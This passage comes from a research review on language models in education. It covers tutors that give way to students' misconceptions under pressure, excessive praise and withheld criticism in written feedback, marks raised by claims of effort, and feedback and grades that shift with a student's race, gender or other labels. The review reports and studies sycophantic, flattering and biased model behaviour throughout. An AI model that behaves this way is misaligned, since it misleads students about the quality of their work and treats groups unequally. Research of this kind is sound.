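| Appealing to feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Using advanced ideas that do not apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude gave way at almost the same rate overall, but GPT-5.2 gave way to appeals to feelings twice as often as Claude. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2, although AISI had found that certainty increased sycophancy. Claude gave way most often when a hesitant student used advanced ideas out of context (27% of cases).

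The 14% figure is uncertain because sycophancy is hard to tell apart from tact. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 labeled none of its own replies as sycophantic. The two researchers reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed, and found ten sycophantic replies that both judges had missed. If those 98 replies were typical, the overall rate would be closer to 23%.

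It is also unclear how often the tutors would have accepted the misconception without pressure, because every dialogue included pressure and the judges scored only the final reply. Kasneci and Kasneci did not measure whether students learned less.

The paper considers the objection that a tutor should sometimes defer to a student's notes, for example when the notes follow a teacher's particular notation. It accepts deference and gentle wording, and counts a tutor as failing only if the tutor endorses a misconception it should correct or leaves unclear whether the idea is wrong.

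A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), tested eleven models in simulated school mathematics conversations. It also found that models that had answered correctly were especially likely to switch to the student's wrong answer if the student cited an authority, and least likely if the student offered reasoning.

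Modesty can also hurt students. When students in the thesis doubted their own correct reasoning, models often diagnosed misconceptions the students did not have. A student who writes "I think I got this wrong" above a good solution may therefore get worse feedback than one who writes nothing.

What students said in earlier chats may matter too, because some chatbots store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The users were invented, and their messages were not specifically about coursework.

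### Effort and hardship

Few studies have tested whether a model gives a higher mark to a student who writes "I worked hard on this" or "I need a pass". *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that claims of effort usually raised older models' marks for incorrect mathematics answers, typically by about 2%, while pleas of hardship mostly did not. On an essay worth 60, a 2% rise would be little more than one mark, but it could still move a student across a grade boundary. The effect could be larger on essays, because they leave more room for judgement than mathematics does.

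Other evidence comes from tasks that resemble marking, and it conflicts. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) added remarks such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and "This is critical for my career" to test questions. It reports that models trained to sound warm were less reliable. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is the cause.

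In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model decided a war crimes appeal with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. Its decisions did not differ reliably, even when it was told to take sympathy into account. A model may treat a formal ruling differently from a chat with an anxious student, and marking resembles both. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that one automated scoring system gave no extra credit for irrelevant added text, which also suggests that a system built for scoring can ignore what students say about their own work.

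*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes courses in which language models helped review students' grade appeals. Some grades changed to "better reflect students' understanding and effort". The study included no comparison with appeals that made the same academic case without mentioning effort, so the changes could have corrected marking errors, rewarded persistence or both.

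*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites evidence that human teachers' earlier experience of a student influences the marks they give later. The gap between supervisors' and second markers' scores for undergraduate research reports may have a similar cause. Neither finding separates the effect of effort from that of ability, because a supervisor who has watched a student work hard has also learned how able the student is. To find out whether models are more easily influenced than teachers by what students say about their work, researchers would need to have both grade the same essays, with and without the same remark from the student.

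Whether effort should count depends on what the mark is for. A course can reasonably give marks for a laboratory notebook, a series of drafts or regular practice. Effort is then part of the rubric, and the marker can check it against dated drafts or attendance records, which are much stronger evidence than a student's claim to have worked hard. If a mark certifies that a nurse can calculate a dose, effort should not count, because the nurse's hard work does not protect a patient who receives the wrong dose.

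Some teachers would argue that weak students give up if their effort never earns anything. A school can address that concern with encouraging comments or a separate effort grade, and leave the achievement mark unchanged. Schools usually handle hardship through extensions and special-circumstances procedures, where staff can ask for evidence. A model that added marks when a student pleaded hardship could compensate that student twice and give nothing to another who had the same difficulties but did not mention them.

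A chatbot can acknowledge effort without changing its judgement of the work, but current models have difficulty doing both. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that when four recent models praised users too much, they mostly praised the answer rather than the effort behind it. Pulipaka and colleagues told their eight models to put accuracy first, which cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But in separate scenarios designed to test empathy, the rate at which Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared, or overrode their choices, rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

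A third set of instructions called for both accuracy and warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well with real students.

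## Do models hold back criticism in written feedback?

Models sometimes hold back criticism, seemingly most often on very weak work. In the closest comparison with teachers, instructors pointed out a misunderstanding in 31.5% of their comments on the weakest answers, while three models did so in 5% to 7% of theirs. But models have also reported faults that did not exist, and some gave hardly any praise.

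Feedback withholding means leaving out substantive criticism that the work calls for. Counting compliments cannot detect it, because a comment can name or miss serious faults however much praise it contains. Researchers have therefore measured how much praise models give, whether the work deserves it, whether the comments name real faults, and whether they match the mark.

### How much do models praise?

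The comparison with teachers comes from *Beyond Score Accuracy*, which covers comments as well as marks. The answers came from 79 computing students at a Spanish university. The models received each answer with the question and the instructor's ideal answer. The researchers searched each comment for typical wording, such as "correctly" for praise and "missing" for an omission.

| Comments by | With praise | Naming an omission | Naming a misconception | With a suggestion |
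|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 63.7% | 77.7% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 63.1% | 6.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5% | 88.5% | 7.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-flash | 87.1% | 60.3% | 4.8% | 89.7% |

The gap in praise between instructors and models was wider for weak work. For answers that instructors had scored 0 to 2 out of 10, 22.6% of the instructors' comments included praise, compared with 47% to 57% of the models' comments.

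The researchers also used software that rates wording from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The instructors' comments averaged −0.07 on the weakest answers and 0.45 on the best. The models' comments averaged 0.17 to 0.26 on the weakest answers and 0.37 to 0.40 across all answers, so they must have been somewhat more positive about better work, although the paper calls their tone uniformly positive.

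*Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found even more praise. All seven models it tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, praised something in every comment, and none named errors in more than 14% of comments. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many errors a teacher would have found in the same work.

In another comparison, by contrast, models gave praise alone far less often than a teacher did. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, had six older models write one comment on each of 1,966 paragraphs from first-year college writing courses. In the composition course, the teacher gave only praise on 27% of the paragraphs in first drafts and 85% in final drafts. No model gave only praise on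 more than 0.2% of paragraphs at any stage. Gemini 2 Flash never did, even when the prompt included examples of it.

The coding rules explain some of this difference. Almousa and colleagues counted a comment as praise only if it raised no issue, so a compliment followed by a suggestion didn't count. In the Spanish study, one comment could count as both praise and a suggestion. But Almousa and colleagues applied their rule to the teacher's comments too, and the teacher still told many students that a paragraph was good without raising an issue. Students who get a suggestion on every paragraph cannot tell which ones are finished.

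### Is the praise deserved?

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied feedback on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* In January 2024, 70 students answered up to 38 questions online, and GPT-4 used the lecturers' solutions to write 2,389 comments on their answers. The researchers took 276 comments on four of the questions and sorted every passage by type.

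| Type of feedback | Comments containing it | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Why the answer was right or wrong | 97% | 43% |
| Whether it was right or wrong | 90% | 13% |
| Praise or other personal remarks | 68% | 3% |
| Strategies for learning | 60% | 16% |
| The underlying concept | 44% | 21% |
| How to check one's own work | 21% | 4% |

GPT-4 adjusted its feedback to the quality of the answer. It praised students with full marks far more often than students with no marks. Students with no marks more often received explanations of the concept and advice on checking their work.

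GPT-4 also praised some answers that were not fully correct. When asked to pick out the measures of central tendency from a list, one student chose the mean and the median but missed the mode. GPT-4 ended its comment with "Good work" and a reminder to answer every part of the question. Herklotz and colleagues link such praise to sycophancy. However, the answer was mostly right, and GPT-4 clearly stated in the same comment that the mode was missing, so the praise did not replace the criticism. The platform had also instructed GPT-4 to always use positive, motivating language, so we can't tell from this exam how much it would have praised students without that instruction.

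Students with the same score did not always get the same help. Of three students who missed the mode, only two received an explanation of what a measure of central tendency is.

*Sycophantic Praise* (June 2026) sets out a way to decide when praise is excessive. It compares the praise in a reply with the amount the user's contribution warrants:

W = α σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

excess = max(0, P − W)

P is the amount of praise in the reply, calculated by scoring the intensity of each sentence that praises the user from 0 to 1 and adding the scores. V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality expected from that user, both from 0 to 1. The logistic function σ bounds the warranted praise W, and the constants α, β₀ and β₁ come from human judgements of 1,000 replies. The calculation treats praise of the person, the process and the outcome separately, then adds the three excesses with different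 weights.

For example, a correct answer to a simple sum has a V of 1. If E is 0.2 for a five-year-old and 1 for an engineer, the child has exceeded expectations by 0.8, while the engineer has only met them. "Great job" may then be fair praise for the child but excessive for the engineer.

The researchers tested four models on school mathematics, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and vague statements that sound profound. In half the tests, the user also asked, "What do you think?" The table shows how often replies contained excessive praise.

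| Model | No request for an opinion | "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The paper's overall rates are 12.0% for Claude, 29.0% for Qwen, 32.3% for DeepSeek and 15.1% for GPT-5.4. The last figure may be a mistake, because GPT-5.4's rates in the two equal halves of the test average 11.2%.

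The rate of excessive praise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but in 41.9% about moral reasoning, where the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. The models most often exaggerated how insightful or original a contribution was. In one case, Claude described a shallow argument for why being a doctor is moral as one that most people would not reach naturally.

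The researchers did not test student essays, but an essay is more like moral reasoning than a chemistry question because it has no single correct answer. The rates also depend on what counts as too much praise. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged some of the replies agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect) and less with the researchers (0.45). The rates measure excessive praise rather than withheld criticism, since a reply can praise too much and still point out the main fault.

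### Do the comments name real faults?

In the Spanish study, instructors mentioned misconceptions two to three times as often as the models did, but their comments were also longer, averaging 59 words compared with 23 to 28. Per word, the models mentioned misconceptions about as often as the instructors. On the weakest answers, however, instructors mentioned them roughly twice as often per word or more, so length does not explain the whole gap.

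The keyword search may have missed some of the models' criticism, because a suggestion such as "explain why the test comes before the code" implies that the explanation is missing, and most of the models' comments included suggestions. But students who have misunderstood an idea need to be told that they are wrong, and a suggestion to add something doesn't do that. The search also could not show whether the misconceptions that instructors and models named were real, or how many both missed.

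Planting faults in a text gives a clearer test, because the researchers know what is wrong with it. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, took 326 short stories and made three damaged versions of each by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models commented on the originals and the damaged versions, and three people rated each of 1,920 comments. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 1 for comments that made suggestions.

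| Model | Would improve the story | Would fix its biggest problem | Would repair the planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Most of the advice was sound, but it often missed the most important fault. The models were better at noticing awkward wording caused by repeated translation than missing or misplaced sentences.

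The prompts allowed a model to reply that a story was already perfect. GPT-4 did so in a quarter of its comments, and 60% of those were about damaged stories. Three-quarters of all the stories were damaged, so a model that gave this verdict at random would have given it to a damaged story 75% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 71% of the time, hardly better than chance. Some of these verdicts were reasonable, since a story can still be good with a sentence missing, and raters agreed with about 57% of the ones GPT-4 gave.

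These models are now old, and the stories were much shorter than most coursework. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) still treat failing to identify the most critical problem as a weakness of model feedback, and they trained a model to address it.

In an example from Almousa and colleagues, a student had written a paragraph about the songs and television shows that she and her twin loved. The teacher praised the details, then asked how they added up to one central idea and who the essay was for. Gemini's comment was that too many sentences began with "I love". Both comments are fair, but if the student followed only Gemini's advice, her paragraph would be smoother and still lack a central idea.

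Models can also criticise too much. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes research in which models often caught nearly all the real errors, but at most 44% of the errors they reported were real. On the Munich exam, GPT-4 told ten students that they had misinterpreted a regression coefficient when they had not. They had written 0.3021 euros where the lecturers' solution had 30 cents.

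About 7% of GPT-4's comments on that exam contained errors or misleading statements. The rate was about 11% for wrong answers and under 3% for correct ones, so the students who most needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one. A test of whether models withhold criticism should therefore count false alarms as well as missed faults, and do the same for teachers' comments on the same work.

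### Do the comments match the mark?

A model's written comments could be gentler or harsher than the mark it gives. To check for this, Mathew and colleagues asked GPT and Llama models for both a mark and an explanation, then used a language classifier to identify praise and criticism of each aspect of the essay, such as its content or organisation.

Models gave higher marks to essays they praised more and lower marks to those they criticised more. They often made almost no criticism of the top-marked essays by undergraduates learning English. On one set of school essays, the pattern was clear for content, organisation and awareness of the audience, but irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and the conventions of writing.

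This consistency does not show that the comments are right. The models' marks agreed only weakly with the human ones, so if a model marks a thin essay too generously, its comments will probably be too generous as well. The researchers had also asked the models to justify their marks, which makes the comments more likely to match the marks. They can still conflict. On the computer vision exam, one model gave an answer zero after listing parts worth 10 points.

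The models also tended to praise and criticise different aspects of an essay. In feedback to the English learners, they praised content most often and criticised language most often. This emphasis may be accurate for people writing in a second language, but a student could conclude that the argument is fine and only the grammar needs work.

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, each model's scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology were closely correlated with one another (0.82 to 0.99), so students could learn little more from the separate scores than from the total about where their work fell short.

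Earlier research used the link between marks and comments to get models to criticise more. Han, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-tutor in EFL Writing Education*, asked GPT-3.5 to comment on essays by students learning English. On a seven-point scale, 21 English education experts rated the comments 5.93 for positive tone but only 3.41 for helpfulness. The researchers then added scores for content, organisation and language to the prompt. These came from a separate scoring program, so GPT-3.5 did not have to judge the essay first.

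When GPT-3.5 was given the scores, its comments became more negative and more direct. The experts rated these comments as more accurate and more helpful, and preferred them in 74% of comparisons, against 12.5% for the original comments. GPT-3.5 could therefore write more useful criticism than it offered by default. However, if the score is too low, the model may look for faults to justify it.

### Does length hide criticism or supply it?

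In the UK study of psychology assignments, human feedback averaged 100 to 200 words, and OPRAISE found that the models' feedback was three to eight times as long. Some focus group participants welcomed the extra detail, while others said it might put them off. When the human and model feedback were the same length, participants found it hard to tell which came from a model.

OPRAISE did not count the criticisms, so its figures do not show what the extra words contained. The short comments in the Spanish study show that models do not always write more than teachers.

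The experiment with damaged stories suggests that longer feedback can include criticism. Comments scored 0.72 for fixing the biggest problem when the prompt asked for a bulleted list and named the kinds of problem to look for, but only 0.44 when it asked the model to find the one problem and describe it in a sentence. However, a list has more chances to include the main fault, and a student may not know which of eight suggestions matters most.

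Longer feedback is not necessarily more critical either. GPT-3.5's more critical comments on the English learners' essays averaged 4.2 sentences, compared with 5 for its original comments. In some of the original comments, much of the text summarised the essay.

### Praise for the student and comments on the work

Much of this research relies on a 2007 review by Hattie and Timperley, which Herklotz and colleagues summarise. The review treats feedback as a way to close the gap between what a student understands and what they are meant to understand. Good feedback answers three questions: what the goal is, how the student is doing, and what to do next.

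Hattie and Timperley distinguish feedback about the task ("Your second paragraph gives no evidence"), the process of doing it ("Outline the argument before you start writing"), how students monitor their own work ("Compare your draft with the criteria before you submit it"), and the student as a person ("You're a brilliant student"). They argue that feedback about the person is rarely effective because it "too often deflects attention from the task".

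Studies classify praise differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Herklotz and colleagues counted "Good job!" as a personal remark, but it could equally refer to the answer. *Sycophantic Praise* has a separate category for praise of the outcome, and most of the praise in its tests fell into it. So although 68% of comments on the Munich exam contained personal remarks, this does not mean that GPT-4 usually told students they were clever.

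The type of praise seems to matter. *Sycophantic Praise* reviews psychological research that links praise of the person to self-worth that depends on success, and praise of the process to greater persistence. Praise can increase motivation, but people are more likely to take it as flattery when it is out of proportion to what they did.

There are good reasons to give gentle feedback. In later work that Herklotz and colleagues also describe, Mandouit and Hattie argue that students use feedback only if the likely improvement seems worth the time, effort and emotional risk. A harsh comment that discourages a student from revising does not help them, even if it is accurate. Other research found that students want some praise to stay motivated. A student in one of OPRAISE's focus groups worried that someone who had worked hard and got terrible feedback from an AI might feel that nobody important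 had read the work.

Teachers' comments aren't always a good standard either. In the Spanish study, only 3.3% of instructors' comments on the weakest answers included suggestions, compared with 60% to 77% of the models' comments. Instructors often told students that an answer was poor without telling them how to improve it.

Feedback can be gentle and still point out the fault. The comment "You've found four relevant studies; now say which of them supports your claim" encourages the student while showing that the argument is incomplete. If the comment ended after the compliment, the student would have no reason to revise.

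Approval from students is a poor test of whether a model has held back criticism, because they may not notice a fault that nobody mentions. In a survey at the end of the Munich course, 93% of respondents rated GPT-4's comments as useful. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes a small experiment with 32 trainee teachers in Germany. It found no reliable difference in how helpful or motivating students found comments from a teacher and from a Llama model when they did not know the source.

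Gentle wording is riskier on a draft than on marked work. A student who reads warm comments next to a low mark can still see that the essay was weak. On a draft without a mark, the comments are the only guide to how serious the problems are, and a model's warm comments on weak work may lead the student to hand it in unchanged.

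## Does the student's identity change the feedback or the mark?

A one-line description of a student can change the feedback a language model writes on an essay. In the most detailed experiment, feedback to some groups contained more words of praise and fewer words about evidence and reasoning. The evidence on marks is patchier. Some models have given certain groups lower marks, but these were not consistently the groups whose feedback changed.

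### The same essay with different labels

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) of Stanford University ran an experiment with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. Half were about whether a school should require community service, and the other half argued that a hill on Mars that looks like a face is a natural landform.

The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment on passages in each essay in the role of a middle school English teacher. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female", and changed nothing else.

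To find the words that distinguished one label's feedback, the researchers pooled all the comments that a model had written with that label and counted each word. They did the same for a comparison label. Suppose a word occurs *a* times in *A* words of feedback with one label, and *b* times in *B* words with the other. In simplified form, the calculation is:

δ = ln[(a / (A − a)) / (b / (B − b))]

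z = δ / √(1/a + 1/b)

The log-odds ratio δ is zero if the word is equally common with both labels. Dividing it by its standard error gives z, which shows whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. For example, if "evidence" occurred 200 times in 50,000 words with one label and 300 times in 50,000 words with the other, δ would be −0.41 and z about −4.5. With counts of 2 and 3, δ would be almost the same but z would be only −0.4. The full method also adjusts each count using the word's frequency in both sets of feedback, which makes the estimates for rare words more stable.

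Tan and colleagues kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. They removed very common words and words from the essay topics, such as "alien", and focused on words that passed the test in more than one model. After merging near-synonyms, they took the 20 words with the highest z for each label and read them in context. The table shows some words from each list.

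| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, stereotype | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, reasoning, argument, error |
| Asian | White | respect, education, great, polished | evidence, counterargument, vague, confusing |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, claim, contradict |
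| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love, convincing | clarity, structure, nuanced, correct |
| Learning disability | No label | great, let's, simpler, shorter | reasoning, analysis, argument, vague |
| English learner | No label | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, reasoning, argument, detail |
| Low achieving | High achieving | error, unclear, vague, proofread | compelling, potential, excellent, depth |

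### What changed in the feedback

Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. GPT-4o wrote "Your personal story is powerful!" to a student labelled Black, but wrote that a student labelled White should provide "more specific evidence from the article". Llama 3.1 8B wrote "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" to a girl, while GPT-4o wrote that a boy should give more evidence or examples to support a claim.

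Comments to students labelled unmotivated sounded like encouragement from a teammate, such as "Interesting start! Let's try to use evidence from the article". Students with a learning disability also got praise ("Great start to your argument!") and then advice to split a sentence into shorter ones.

Some comments relied on stereotypes. GPT-4o advised a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail", and suggested that a student labelled Hispanic mention family responsibilities. GPT-3.5 told a girl that community service could benefit "girls like us".

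Labeling a student an English learner or a low achiever made the feedback less friendly. English learners received spelling and grammar corrections instead of comments on their ideas. Low achievers received short corrections such as "Please fix the spelling error", while high achievers were told they had raised "a compelling argument".

The word lists support some of these conclusions better than others. The list for Black students contains several clear words of praise, but the list for Hispanic students is mostly about culture and language. The paper groups Black students with those whose feedback assumed weak English, although "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in feedback to students labelled Black than to those labelled White. Feedback to students labelled unmotivated used "why", "how", "specific" and "explain" more often, which suggests some of it did ask for better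 arguments. The researchers did not count the criticisms in each set of comments, so the lists show a change of emphasis but not how many faults went unmentioned.

Tan and colleagues measured the size of the shift by calculating what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 words on each list, again leaving out common and topic words. Words on the list for the Black label made up about 1.0% of feedback with no label, 1.4% with the White label and 2.9% with the Black label. The share for the unmotivated list rose from 5.8% with no label to 10.1% with the unmotivated label, while the share for the female list rose only from 6.1% to 6.7% with the female label. These increases are probably somewhat too large because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback they measured.

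The results for race and gender also depended on the essay topic. The two topics shared only 24% to 38% of the top words for those labels, compared with 63% to 72% for the other labels, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

### Names and newer models

Teachers are unlikely to tell a chatbot a student's race. But The Hechinger Report, an education news site, points out that many learning platforms already store details such as language status and past achievement, and a model built into a platform could receive these details automatically. A student's name might also influence a model.

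Tan and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Names associated with Black students led to more words from the Black list. Names that were not typically White or male led to slightly more words from the learning-disability and unmotivated lists. But these effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the explicit labels.

All four models were old by the time the paper appeared. The experiment did not include newer models such as ChatGPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 (Sparks, 2026, *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*).

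*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested some models released after those four, though only for gender. Six models commented on 600 school essays attributed to "John" from an all-boys school, "Emily" from an all-girls school or "Alex" from a mixed one. The researchers used software to convert each comment into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar meanings, and measured the distance between the lists for different students.

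The description reliably changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini (about 0.2 standard deviations), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.6) and large for Llama 3 8B (more than 1). Newer models may be less sensitive to such descriptions, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

A distance shows that the feedback changed, but not whether it got better or worse. Du and colleagues therefore read samples from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, the two models with the largest effects. They report that feedback to boys left more choices to the student, while feedback to girls was more personal but also more directive. GPT-4o mini's wording differed only slightly. Its score for phrases that support a student's independence was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. Alex's score was the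 lowest, so the model was not simply less supportive of girls.

Du and colleagues also swapped gendered words in the essays themselves. Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback from all six models, but the reverse had no clear effect. Some swaps may have introduced errors. In one essay, "Seagoing Cowboys", the name of a real historical group, became "Seagoing Cowgirls", and a model could reasonably comment on that.

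### The same pattern in teachers

Psychologists found a similar pattern in people long before language models could comment on essays. They call it positive feedback bias, which means giving minority students more praise and less criticism for work of the same quality. In an early experiment, reported in *Feedback to minorities* (Harber, 1998), White undergraduates commenting on essays by a fellow student were less critical when they thought the writer was Black.

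Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes a later study, led by Harber, in which 113 White school teachers commented on a poorly written essay that they believed was by a Black, Latino or White student. The only clue to the student's race was a name, according to *Study: Teachers Judge Work by Minority Students Less Critically* (Rebora, 2012). Teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Black or Latino.

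Washington Monthly's *the soft bigotry of low expectations quantified* (2012) reports that the bias towards Black students was absent among teachers who felt supported by colleagues and administrators, but that support made no difference to the bias towards Latino students.

One explanation is the feedback withholding bias that Croft and Schmader described in 2012, in which evaluators who worry about appearing racist leave out criticism of minority students' work. A language model could learn this pattern from text written by people with this worry. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models were "picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". That is plausible, but the experiment did not test where the bias came from.

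*You did incredibly well!* (Schoneveld and Brummelman, 2023) reviews similar findings from other countries. German teachers wrote more positive comments to students of Turkish background, and White Canadian evaluators criticised Aboriginal students less but praised them just as often.

In their own experiment, 106 primary school teachers read about equally successful children from rich and poor families. Inflated praise such as "You did incredibly well!" made up 23% of the praise for poor children and 14% of the praise for rich ones. When 63 pupils aged 10 to 13 compared two children with the same score, 79% thought the one who received inflated praise was less smart than the one who received modest praise.

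Human bias can also work against students. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) cites research suggesting that science teachers in the United States may expect less of English learners and assess them accordingly. This bias resembles the corrections that models gave to English learners more than the praise they gave to Black students.

Not all evaluators change their feedback based on the student's identity. *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias* found that examiners in undergraduate clinical exams gave Asian and White students the same balance of positive and negative comments, with more negative than positive comments for both groups. An exam with clearly defined skills may leave examiners less room for bias than an essay does.

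### Adapting to a student or expecting less

Good teachers adjust their feedback to the student, so a model that does the same is not necessarily biased. Tan and colleagues agree, and suggest that responding to a student's needs may be better than ignoring them. But they object that the models follow assumptions nobody has chosen or made public.

In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (2026), Tan adds that a teacher who knows a student well might reasonably decide, case by case, to start with encouragement or concentrate on grammar. The models instead applied the same pattern to every student with the same label. The labels often had about ten times as much effect on the feedback's wording as the essay's real score or the writer's real background.

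Adapted feedback changes how a student reaches a goal without lowering the goal. For example, a student with dyslexia may find it easier to work on one short comment at a time. If those comments ask only for shorter sentences and never for the missing counterargument, the teacher has lowered expectations and accepted a weaker essay.

The same distinction applies to English learners. Correcting their grammar can help them, and a teacher may want to do that first. But each essay contained the same grammar mistakes with and without the label, and when the label was present, grammar corrections replaced comments on the argument.

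It also matters whether the information is relevant. Schools designate students as English learners because of their English, so a teacher has some reason to consider that designation. A teacher can't reliably judge a student's English from the label "Hispanic", and the essay itself shows how well the student writes. Yet that label also led to more comments about English and vocabulary.

Defenders of personalised feedback could reply that culturally responsive teaching, which draws on students' identities and experiences, can engage them more. A Black student who has written about a personal experience may welcome a suggestion to develop it. The same suggestion is much less useful in an essay about the geology of Mars, and it should not replace a request for evidence.

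Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher interviewed by Sparks, avoids the problem by telling her AI writing coach about the student's work instead of the student's identity or motivation. For example, she might write that a student usually produces one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five.

### Marks when the model has clues about the student

Several experiments, mostly with older models, have tested whether clues about a student's identity change marks. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks in education, describes a test in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different student profiles. The scores changed with the student's race, social class and type of school. They also depended on the order of the requests within a conversation, so the model may have been comparing the students with one another.

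In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) had ChatGPT mark a third-grader's story. It gave the story 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as White, and 0 when Hardy changed only that word to "Black". This is a single pair of replies, and a chatbot's marks can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the example does not show how often this happens.

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* had eight models each mark two versions of a mathematics assignment 30 times. One version mentioned an expensive grocery shop, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentioned a discount shop, a pickup truck and quinceañeras (a Latin American celebration of a girl's 15th birthday). The mathematics was identical in both, with four of six answers correct.

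Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the second version 10.2 points lower on average, and GPT-4 Turbo marked it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no reliable difference. The other five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gave full marks to both versions every time, although the work deserved 67%. Because these five missed every error, their equal marks don't show whether they would be fair if they marked accurately. The clues also mixed social class with ethnicity, so it is unclear which one affected the marks.

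### Marks when the model has only the essay

A model can also mark groups differently even when it is given no description of the student. In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 school essays on a scale of 1 to 6, according to The Hechinger Report. Its marks were about 0.9 points below the human marks for White, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points below for Asian Americans.

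The extra penalty could arise because GPT-4o compresses the differences between essays. Asian Americans had the highest human marks, averaging 4.3 compared with 3.7 for all students, a gap of 0.6 points. GPT-4o's averages were 3.2 and 2.8, a gap of 0.4. A model that shrank every difference between essays by a third would produce this result without responding to ethnicity. GPT-4o did avoid high marks, giving a 6 to only three essays, while the human raters gave a 6 to 732.

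Even if compression is the cause, the group with the best essays still loses the most marks, but the remedy would be to correct the scale for everyone rather than adjust marks by ethnicity. An older ETS program called e-rater erred in the opposite direction, tending to give test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than people did.

A larger study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), tested for bias by first language. It used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The marker was a version of Gemma 3 27B further trained on 480 human-marked essays. Human raters' scores were available only as three broad bands (low, medium and high).

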